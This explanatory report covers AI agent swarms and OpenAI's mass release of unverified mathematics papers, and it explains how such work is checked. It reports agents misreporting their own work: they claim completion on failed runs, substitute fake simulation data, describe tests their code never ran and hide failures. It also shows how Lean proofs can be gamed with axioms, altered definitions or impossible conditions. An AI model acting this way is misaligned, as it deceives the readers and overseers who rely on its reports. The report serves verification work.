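# AI agents that publish unverified research, and the reliability of online knowledge

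## How AI agents came to publish more research than anyone has checked

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a mathematical solver, and runs in a loop. It takes a step, receives the result and picks the next step, and can continue for hours or days with little supervision. A swarm is many agents working on the same problem or field at once. During 2026, companies and individual researchers set agents to work on open research problems, and the agents wrote up their findings faster than anyone could read them. Much of that writing is now online. Some of it is correct and new, some is wrong, and a large part has not yet been verified.

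This report calls all of these write-ups research notes, whether they are working files or paper-length drafts. A note is unverified if it went online before anyone independent of its production had established that it is correct. Researchers usually post drafts on a preprint server, an archive such as arXiv that screens papers lightly and puts them online before peer review. In peer review, other experts judge the work for a journal or conference. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can also check every step of a mathematical proof written as code. Once a note is online, its claims can appear in an AI summary, an answer that a search engine or chatbot writes from web pages it has retrieved. People who read the summary may never see the note itself.

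Systems that write whole papers have existed since 2024. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Most early agents worked in machine learning or data analysis, on a question or dataset that a person had chosen. In the summer of 2026, agents took on harder problems. OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems in mathematics in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost roughly 2,000 dollars in tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. In September, OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours and proved that the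 Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under a smooth external force, can break down in finite time.

Both results came from a company with a model that nobody else could use, but the run that best shows the new situation did not require such a model.

### One run from start to finish

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, spent early 2026 building software to help AI systems do research under close human direction. Several versions of the software produced nothing they could judge, and they then stopped directing the AI systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the three-part procedure they used instead.

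The first is a statement of scope. The narrowest scope was a single topic, quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems (a way of solving optimisation problems on a quantum computer). The widest was a whole field, mixed-integer nonlinear programming, where some variables must be whole numbers and the relations between them are curved. In several runs, the scope was a field plus the interests of a named researcher, which the agents used to judge relevance. The prompts included instructions to put importance and usefulness ahead of quantity, but no scientific ideas, and the agents chose the problems.

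The agents also had a collection of papers, which they had mostly assembled themselves, along with solvers, licences and permission to install anything else. They had full access to the machine they ran on. The authors concede that they gave security less thought than it deserves and advise others to use a dedicated machine or container with limited credentials.

The third part is an instruction to keep making progress, even after reaching a publishable result, which was to be treated as a milestone. Every result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work, and the agents had to correct any problems found in review. They also had to keep negative results and small findings. Later prompts included instructions to write Lean proofs of whatever the agents judged worth proving. They also included instructions to write papers, with five new reviewers at every stage of the writing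 and further rounds of review until no major issue remained.

Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which anyone could buy at the time; the earliest used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running one company's model checked work done with the other's, although OpenAI's models produced most of the work and did most of the reviewing. Across all the runs, thousands of agents ran on one computer. The two men paid $800 a month for four $200 subscriptions. At the providers' pay-per-use rates, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, according to a rough estimate from the session logs.

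The work took a few weeks, but the two men estimate that the agents were idle for most of that time because the subscriptions limit how much a customer may use in a given period. On its first day alone, one run produced more notes than the men could have read in a week. Starting from an empty folder, the agents could produce a full set of notes in about a day and a formatted paper draft some hours later.

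Gusev and Bernal Neira froze the corpus for release on 25 September 2026, when it contained 1,699 pages of drafts. They group it into 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programs of laboratory experiments. No one has carried out any of these experiments.

| Area | Items | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 potential papers | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 potential papers | 5 | 567 |
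| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 potential papers | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 potential papers | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump) | 2 potential papers | 1 | 59 |
| Heterogeneous catalysis | 8 experimental programs | none | 33 |

Nine of the potential papers without their own drafts share one long summary document, and fourteen exist only as notes. Most of the claims are modest, such as a sharper constant in a known bound or a fast algorithm for a special case. A few are more ambitious, and one draft contains a claimed disproof of a published conjecture.

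Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of this research they checked. Because they checked only part of it and had run the agents themselves, their review cannot establish how many errors the rest contains, and they give no estimate. They expect the drafts to fare about as well as a batch of human submissions, with some needing major revision and some not surviving review, but they call this an expectation, not a finding. Some claims have Lean proofs, but the two had not yet checked whether the formal statements match what the drafts claim.

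In one episode from the corpus, agents built a pipeline that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems and gives each bound a certificate, which is a file of evidence that a separate program can check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the repair, 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new campaign certified 203. The audit found invalid justifications but did not show that any bound was false. Agents found and fixed the fault before a person had looked, as with every known error in the corpus. But the first count was too high by a third, even though the procedure required a fresh review of every result, and anyone who had stopped the run a little earlier would have published that count.

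### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

Two weeks before releasing the results, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model in training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts under its own name, grouped into 372 sets of related results. A set can contain a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs of the same result, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of discoveries. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own classification, the manuscripts fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent.

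The manuscripts went to GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub has no moderators who look over a paper before it appears, so the manuscripts didn't get even the light screening of a preprint server. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI described its rules for revising and citing the papers and said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. It also promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

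OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and 100 to 1,000 dollars. One exception, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably used far more computing power.

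OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, or nearly eleven attempts for every published set. The three-hour average describes the results, but the failures used computing power too. If each failed attempt used as much as a successful one, a published result cost somewhere between 1,000 and 11,000 dollars, which is still cheap for a theorem. The public sees only about a tenth of what the model was set to do, after someone or something has sorted the apparent successes from the rest. Because bad attempts far outnumber good ones, a sorting step that lets through even a small share of them can add a noticeable number of wrong proofs to the collection. For example, if it wrongly passed 1 percent of 3,600 failures, 36 of the 372 results would be wrong, close to one in ten.

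Outsiders can see little of how the papers were produced. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and, according to Leech and colleagues, the prompts for the same ten. Nobody outside the company could run the model. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but the company declined. Skye Jacobs, in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), cautions that the volume of papers does not establish their accuracy.

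In notes accompanying the manuscripts, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI said they were at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The warning proved right within a day, when the company withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The advisory group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement. In a statement included in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), it described publication as the beginning of the process by which mathematicians come to understand the work.

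### The author who has not read the paper

Journals, conferences and preprint servers all assume that authors have checked their work before submitting it and answer for it. Reviewers then check it again. The releases from two Purdue researchers with four subscriptions and from a company with an unreleased model both depart from this custom at the first step, the author's own check. Gusev and Bernal Neira believe that when one person can produce more than they can review, that check is already missing, and no amount of later review replaces it.

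The old assumption held because research was slow, not because authors were especially conscientious. Someone who had spent months on a proof had been through it many times, and could hardly put their name to more work than they understood. The effort required also kept people out. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the expertise, labour and time needed to produce a plausible paper roughly filtered out unreliable ones, and that peer review, citations and journal prestige were all calibrated to that filter. Ma argues that these checks can work exactly as before and still lose their ability to distinguish reliable papers from unreliable ones, because producing a paper that looks serious no longer takes serious effort.

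The Purdue drafts come with proof checks, searches for earlier versions of the same result, numerical tests and, in several cases, a simulated referee's report and a revision responding to it. In a human paper these would be signs that somebody had gone over the work with care, but here agents produced them all. They are still real evidence, since a numerical test can fail no matter who runs it, but they don't show that a person has read the paper. Polished prose is weak evidence too, because whether a result is correct does not depend on the write-up. By the authors' rough estimate, writing up a body of results used more tokens than obtaining them.

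Both releases disclosed that no one had checked the research beforehand, which sets them apart from a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers to people who need publications. But readers still need the materials from the run to check the research themselves, and these are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

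### What a paper costs to make and to check

The 53 items in the Purdue corpus, counting both potential papers and experimental programs, cost about 15 dollars each when one month's subscriptions are divided among them, or about 280 dollars each at pay-per-use rates. The company Sakana AI gave a figure similar to the lower one in 2024, when it said its AI Scientist, an early system for writing machine-learning papers, needed less than 15 dollars a paper, though its developers also documented invented citations. Google's ScientistTwo cost far more, averaging about 3,800 dollars for each machine-learning problem it worked on.

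Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that an expert needs three working days per item to check correctness, novelty and usefulness and to see that somebody makes the corrections. At that rate, checking all the items would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The three-day figure is not measured, and they think it is more likely too low than too high. Even at three days, or 24 hours, per item, checking would cost no more than production only if the expert worked for about 12 dollars an hour, based on the pay-per-use price of production, or 63 cents an hour, based on the subscription price.

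A paper has to be produced only once, but everyone who wants to rely on it has to check it again, unless an earlier reader has left a record that others can trust. Ma sees this asymmetry as the central problem and doubts that better AI will remove it. He argues that careless or dishonest authors can always use worse systems, and that a stronger checker still has to work through papers one at a time, while a stronger generator lets a single actor produce many more of them.

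That second argument seems weaker than the first. Agents can review in swarms as easily as they write, as the Purdue runs showed, and Ma bases his low opinion of automated checking on tests of models that newer ones have since replaced. Whether checking stays laborious therefore depends on how far people can trust agents' reviews, which the Purdue authors had not measured for their own corpus. They think agents may already review as well as most people in some theoretical fields, but that somebody has to test this before anyone relies on it.

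Until then, slow checking by experts limits how quickly the research can be verified. At three days for each of OpenAI's 372 sets, one expert would need more than 1,100 working days, or over four years, to check what the company posted on one Tuesday in October. The sets range from number theory to computer science, so no single expert could check them all, and few people could get through a 199-page proof in three days.

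## Finding out how much of a batch is wrong, and why

People will start using a batch like OpenAI's long before anyone has read all of it, so they need some idea of how much is wrong. A note can be wrong in several ways. For example, it might correctly prove a statement nobody asked about, or contain a true result that someone had already published. A check that catches one of these faults can miss the other, so an error rate means little unless the checkers say which faults they counted.

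### Where runs go wrong

An agent can fail by solving a different problem from the one the problem's author had in mind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how common this is. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public website listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, a language model that reads the finished proofs, kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

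The other 50 proofs were valid but of no use. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions for technical terms, so it often read a term in a legitimate but unintended sense, which frequently made the problem trivial. Some of the mistakes were much older. The website had accurately copied problem 75 from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia correctly solved this non-trivial question. Outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated it.

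The risk grows when agents also collect the problems. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract about 3,800 open problems from research papers, then had their own system, also called Bolzano, try to solve them. Some of the proofs settled weaker versions of the original problems. Agents can misread data in a similar way. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, gives the example of magnetic hysteresis, in which a material's response depends on its history. Agents may recognise the effect but still fit the measurements as an ordinary curve, losing the order in which the instrument recorded them.

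A correct answer to the right question may already be known. Of Aletheia's 13 useful answers, five pointed to solutions already in print, four were rediscoveries, and four seem to be new. The team had once counted nine as new, but the number fell as they searched the literature, asked outside experts and finally published, and they still call their count an upper limit. One answer was a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and another was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Searching for earlier solutions took more work than checking the proofs. Ding and colleagues found that only 38 percent of the research systems they examined reported any method for checking novelty.

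An agent may also reuse work without credit, because a model can absorb a solution in training and reproduce it later. This came up in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second round, several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing from an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line. The solutions kept the paper's terms and labels but never cited it.

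Other solutions cited papers that do not contain the claimed result, even though the software running the models tried to check citations. Such citations are harder to catch than invented titles because a quick search will find the paper. Data can have the same defect. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate scientific software, sorted 91 failed runs on simulation tasks by the earliest fault that decided the outcome. In at least four of them, the agent had delivered numbers from a substitute for the simulation, which look no different in a table from real simulation results.

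The text can also describe a test that the code never performed. Numerical calculations usually cut off an infinite sum or a fine grid, and researchers check convergence by moving the cut-off to see whether the answer changes. In one *SciWorkBench* case, an agent's convergence checks apparently confirmed that the runs had finished, but not that the calculation responded to the cut-off. If a program doesn't use the cut-off, moving it never changes the answer, and the write-up can report perfect convergence.

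Sometimes the agent runs the right test and then ignores the result. *OSWorld-Science* describes agents that solved the equations correctly and ran several validation steps, but never compared the result of a check with the tolerance it was meant to test.

Finally, an agent can report a failed run as finished. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested twelve models, released up to August 2026, on 97 workflows in chemistry, materials and the life sciences. Each workflow came with fixed data and a list of files to deliver. The two best combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Grok 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, each completed 20 of the 97. For the ten models that ran in Claude Code, *FrontierChallenge* also searched each final message for words that claim completion, and found them in 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5 percent) and in 90.1 percent of the 121 successful ones. A claim of completion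 is therefore very weak evidence. Among these runs, it raises the chance that the work is complete from 12.5 percent to about 14.5 percent.

A run failed if it missed any one requirement, so many failures were near misses. The best average score was 87.9 out of 100, and in electrochemistry and environmental science one configuration averaged 94.9 without completing any task. False announcements were less common among runs that scored below 50, at 61.2 percent. When language models graded how the agents worked, every configuration got its lowest marks for checking the limits of its results and reasoning about failure.

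In research with no list of required files, the gap can be wider. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics, on four research-style analyses. In the analysis of the galaxy NGC 3198, all five trials ran to completion but scored 0.05 for agreement with published values, compared with 0.97 for an analysis of supernovae. CMBAgent failed the test of disclosing its own failures in all four analyses.

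The software around an agent can make failures harder to hide. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ocean temperatures run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly weak model. The software marks a project that uses up its permitted rounds as blocked, even if its tasks look complete. The agent also decided in advance what would count as success for one forecasting method. The method failed at all four time horizons, and the paper reports it as refuted. This is a single run described by the people who built the system, but neither rule requires a stronger model.

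### Why a long, careful write-up can hide a fault

First Proof's referees noticed that AI solutions tended to work out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". The extra detail makes errors harder to find. If one step in a 100-step proof is broken, a referee who checks ten at random will miss it nine times out of ten, having seen only correct, careful work. It makes more sense to start with the step on which everything depends, but finding it takes an expert.

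Mathematicians also use phrases like "standard arguments" honestly, so experts can disagree about whether one hides a gap in a proof. Aletheia's proof for problem 1051 relied on "standard comparison theorems" at an important point. Four mathematicians accepted the proof and a fifth marked it incorrect. They could not settle the disagreement by debate, and Feng and colleagues printed a proof from another run instead. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings of the second First Proof round.

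A model can write a well-organised paper in support of a claim that lies outside science. *PseudoBench* (2026) collected 200 such claims, including designs for perpetual motion machines, and told seven agent systems to carry out research supporting each one and write a paper. Six of the systems ran on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. They almost never explicitly refused, and their average time per report ranged from three and a half to fourteen minutes. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave every system an average of more than 80 out of 100 for the quality of its reports as papers. The reports kept claims in physics, engineering and earth science more intact than claims in mathematics or mysticism. *PseudoBench* suggests that this is because formulas and models give an agent something to build on, while a calculation can refute a mathematical claim directly.

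The benchmark's best-known figure, a top resistance score of 27.4 percent, is 100 minus the average of the scores for quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. It is easily misread as a refusal rate, but a badly written report counts as resistance just as an honest one does. The agents were also told to support the claim, so the test measures how readily they follow a bad premise, not how often they go wrong on a sound problem. Newer models have since replaced both models tested. Still, agents can evidently produce a complete structure, a tidy argument and a full set of references with ease, even when the claim is nonsense.

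### When notes build on notes

During a long run, agents build on earlier notes, so one error can spread. In Bolzano, several agents work on a problem in parallel from shared documents, and a language model acting as verifier decides what to add to them. If it accepts a false lemma (an intermediate result), later agents will read it there, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that they may repeat it with increasing confidence.

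Bad records can also make sound work look wrong. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which an agent announced that it had solved a problem, but its answer was wrong. Two of three verifiers rejected the proof on its merits. The third never judged it because the request to the model failed, and the software stored that failure as a rejection. Rejecting the proof was correct this time, but the record looks like a unanimous verdict, and the same rule could make it seem that a reviewer had found a flaw in a sound proof.

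Small error rates add up when a conclusion depends on many steps. If there are 40 steps and each is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is about 67 percent (0.99 to the power of 40). With 200 steps, it is about 13 percent.

This calculation is exact if 99 percent is the chance that a step is right when all the steps before it were right. If 99 percent is an average over many runs, multiplying also assumes that errors occur independently. In agent research they often don't, because one misread definition can make thirty steps wrong in one run and none in the next. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, and more chains are entirely correct than the multiplication predicts. Without any assumption about clustering, a 40-step chain with this average is entirely correct between 60 and 99 percent of the time. For 200 steps the range is 0 to 99 percent, so the average alone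 is almost no help in estimating how many chains are correct.

A broken step does not always make the conclusion false. A lemma with a bad proof may still be true, or the conclusion may not depend on it. For example, the audit of the Purdue bounds found bad justifications but no false bounds.

Fixing errors between steps changes the overall error rate more than anything else. In the table below, the error rate is still 1 percent per step, but a reviewer finds and correctly fixes some share of the errors before the next step begins.

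| Errors fixed at each step | All 40 steps right | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 98% |

So long runs can be reliable with good enough review, but only if the shares in the table hold for the mistakes that agents actually make. A reviewer that misreads a definition in the same way as the author will miss every error that follows from the misreading, however well it catches others. Agents also have to redo everything that depends on a repaired step, as the Purdue agents did with their old certificates, because errors remain in notes that nobody rechecks.

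### How newer models do

Feng and colleagues' figures are a year old and come from a model that Google has since replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation found in testing is evidence about one model on one date. Later tests show better results, though few are as thorough.

Bolzano's four experiments come closest to repeating the Erdős screening. The system flagged 250 promising answers when it used GPT-5.5 on 1,600 problems from new preprints, and Zámečník and colleagues estimate that 90 of them, or 36 percent, were real solutions. When it used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,780 problems from older conference papers and a workshop, it flagged 194, and they estimate that about 120, or 62 percent, were real. The problems were different too, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement. Language models also made some of the assessments behind these estimates.

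The remaining experiment used 420 problems from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The team reported only four of the 41 promising answers, the ones that it had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. For two of the four, those authors reviewed the main idea but not the full proof. The other 37 answers are not known to be wrong.

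First Proof has the most careful grading. For the second round, the organisers ran four publicly available systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026 on ten problems with known but unpublished solutions. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions, at least two to each, without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed minor revisions at most. On one problem, no system made substantial progress.

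The best system, ProofCouncil, lets models from several companies consult one another. Its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports that referees accepted its solutions to six problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, puts the number at six or seven, because some solutions fell on the border between minor and major revisions, and gives four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a much worse figure from the same set of proofs. It excluded the system with the most errors and every proof on which the referees disagreed, and counted 13 of the remaining 16 as flawed. That selection makes the figure useless as an error rate for the round, but it shows how much the result depends on which proofs people count.

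The third round, whose solutions came out on 14 October 2026, included newer models. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. A wrong answer could cost points, and Siege declined to answer five problems. It therefore produced at most two bad papers, while GPT-6 Astra could have produced three. Declining reduced the number of bad papers, but two bad papers out of five is a higher share than three out of ten.

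Ten problems are too few for a precise rate. Even in a random sample, seven correct out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. These problems were not a random sample, because in the second round the organisers kept only those that several public models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. A swarm that chooses its own problems, as in the Purdue runs, may choose easier ones and make fewer errors, or choose vague ones and misread more of them. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model may have a different success rate.

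### Successes without the number of attempts

Most people hear about research by AI through announcements of solved problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call "a numerator without a denominator". An error rate can't be calculated from a list of successes alone.

The missing number hides how often a system succeeds, and this affects how many of its published results are wrong. Suppose a share *s* of all attempts gives a correct result, and a screening step passes 90 percent of correct results and 5 percent of wrong ones. The share of wrong results among those it passes is then

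0.05(1 − *s*) / (0.9*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)).

If half of all attempts succeed, about 5 percent of the published results are wrong. If only 2 percent succeed, about 73 percent are wrong, even with the same screening. Someone who sees only the published results cannot tell which case applies.

In statistical work, repeated attempts also create false results. If agents test twenty effects that do not exist, using independent data and the customary 5 percent threshold, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look real. A paper that reports only that result can mislead even if it describes its data and test correctly.

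Knowing the number of attempts gives a useful success rate only if the successes are all of one kind. Feng and colleagues report 13 useful answers out of 700, or just under 2 percent, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and that some of the 700 problems may not have been open. The screening also doesn't show how good Aletheia's verifier is, because nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected. Collecting more announcements doesn't help either. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims about open problems from AI-assisted papers, but declines to treat the list as a count of problems solved.

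FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the number of attempts in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all of them open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and only a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean counted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. The failed attempts cost money, but the Lean check kept them from adding any false results, so Astra's 97 percent failure rate is not an error rate.

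Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported the failures. Across all attempts, the model resolved five of the conjectures at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts on one and all four on another, but in only one of three attempts on each of two others. It completed 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures and resolved none of them. Altogether, about 7 percent of completed attempts succeeded, and the computing cost more than 220,000 dollars. It would have been true to announce only that Astra had solved five hard Erdős problems, one of them dating from 1931, but readers would not have learned how often it failed or how much the computing cost.

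The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), also lists solutions found outside the benchmark run. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The run's low scores are therefore already a poor guide to what AI can do on these problems. But 17 of 68 is not a success rate, because the page lists a problem as solved no matter who solved it or how many attempts it took.

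## Checking a result with a proof assistant

Epoch AI's benchmark counted only results that passed a check in Lean, the strongest evidence a research note can include. But a Lean check confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone still has to verify that this statement matches the one in the paper, and mathematicians have barely begun to do this for the mathematics that agents posted in 2026.

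### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier results or from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however clumsy it is. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved.

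Most projects build on Mathlib, a large library that human experts have checked, so words such as "prime" have an agreed meaning. A project has to define anything Mathlib lacks, and the kernel cannot check whether a definition has the intended meaning. If a file defines "prime" in a way that includes 1, its theorems about "primes" apply to a different set of numbers.

The official guide from Lean's developers makes the same distinction between whether a proof is valid and whether it proves the intended statement. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, meaning code that actively misleads the user or exploits bugs. An agent can produce such code without bad intentions, because if its task is to make a file compile, it may find the same shortcuts an attacker would.

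### The checks, in order

The first step is to compile the code. *Did you prove it?*, a checklist from the Lean community, calls for a properly formatted repository rather than a loose file, and for a build that finishes without errors. It also covers whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. If that file is left out, a successful build only shows that other files compile.

For the largest proofs, few people can even compile the code. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to look at the 13 million lines of code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how his own machine ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until it had compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because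 AI-generated code can in theory delete the user's files.

A Lean author who has not finished a proof can write the placeholder "sorry" instead, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Searching the main file for "sorry" is not enough, because the theorem may rely on an unfinished lemma in another file. The blue double check marks in Lean's editor don't help either, since they appear even when a theorem depends on incomplete proofs.

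The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, catches both cases. It lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other results, and an unfinished proof shows up as `sorryAx`. According to Lean's guide, the list should contain nothing except three standard axioms:

- `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other;
- `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal once a definition has grouped them together;
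- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection that has one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an agent that can't prove a lemma can declare it an axiom, and everything that depends on it will compile.

These checks all run inside a system that the submitted code can interfere with, so for proofs nobody has reviewed, the guide also recommends Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers launched in June 2026. It runs the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof and checks it again independently. A cautious reader can also check the proof with nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's kernel, so that an invalid proof accepted because of a bug in one kernel would still have to pass the other.

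The last step is to read the definitions and compare the formal statement with the claim. No tool in the sequence replaces this step. Sonny demonstrates this in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* with one honest file and six deceptive ones, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven tiny files build successfully. Two of the tricks use an axiom or a placeholder, and listing the axioms exposes them. One avoids the kernel, so a separate check of the proof catches it. The other three change a definition or a type and pass every automated check, including nanoda, so only someone who reads the file can spot them.

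The amount there is to read varies enormously. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues point out leaves little room for rigging. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib.

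The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the proof's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions among more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

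This is better evidence than it sounds, because if a slip in a definition replaced one of the groups on the list with something else, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But the argument fails if the slip lets too much onto the list. For example, a list that accidentally included every group would be very easy to prove complete.

### A theorem about nothing

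A formal statement can also be true because no case ever meets its conditions. Suppose a paper makes a claim about whole numbers *a* and *b*, where *a* is smaller than *b*. An agent translates the condition as "*a* − *b* is less than zero", which looks equivalent. The conclusion, deliberately absurd in this example, is that *a* is twice *b*.

```
theorem demo (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : a = 2 * b :=
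  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

Lean accepts this proof, which contains no placeholder and no suspicious axiom. The type `Nat` contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction in it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and no choice of *a* and *b* makes `a - b` negative. The theorem applies only to pairs for which `a - b` is negative, so it has no counterexamples. Its one-line proof only shows that this condition is impossible, so the same line would "prove" any other conclusion, including a famous conjecture.

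A reader can catch this by requiring a Lean proof that some *a* and *b* satisfy the theorem's conditions before accepting it. The numbers 3 and 5 satisfy the correct condition, `a < b`, but no pair satisfies the faulty one. The test needs some judgement, because some theorems are meant to have impossible conditions. Many legitimate theorems say that something does not exist, and a formal version may assume that it does and derive a contradiction.

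A mistake can also make the formal statement too strong. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved, even though the definition compiles. A statement that is too strong therefore blocks false proofs, but an agent that may also submit disproofs could refute this one in one line and claim to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

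Both kinds of mistake become more serious when agents work through a long list of formal problems, because a faulty statement is often far easier than the real one. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used Lean-checked search to resolve 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5 percent. Suppose a list has 2,000 formal statements, 2 percent of them (an invented figure) are faulty in a way that makes them easy, and agents solve all of those and 2.5 percent of the rest. They would produce 40 proofs of faulty statements and 49 real solutions. Lean would accept all 89, although 45 percent would be proofs of faulty statements. The same team proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), about 9 percent. At that success rate, the faulty share would be about 19 percent.

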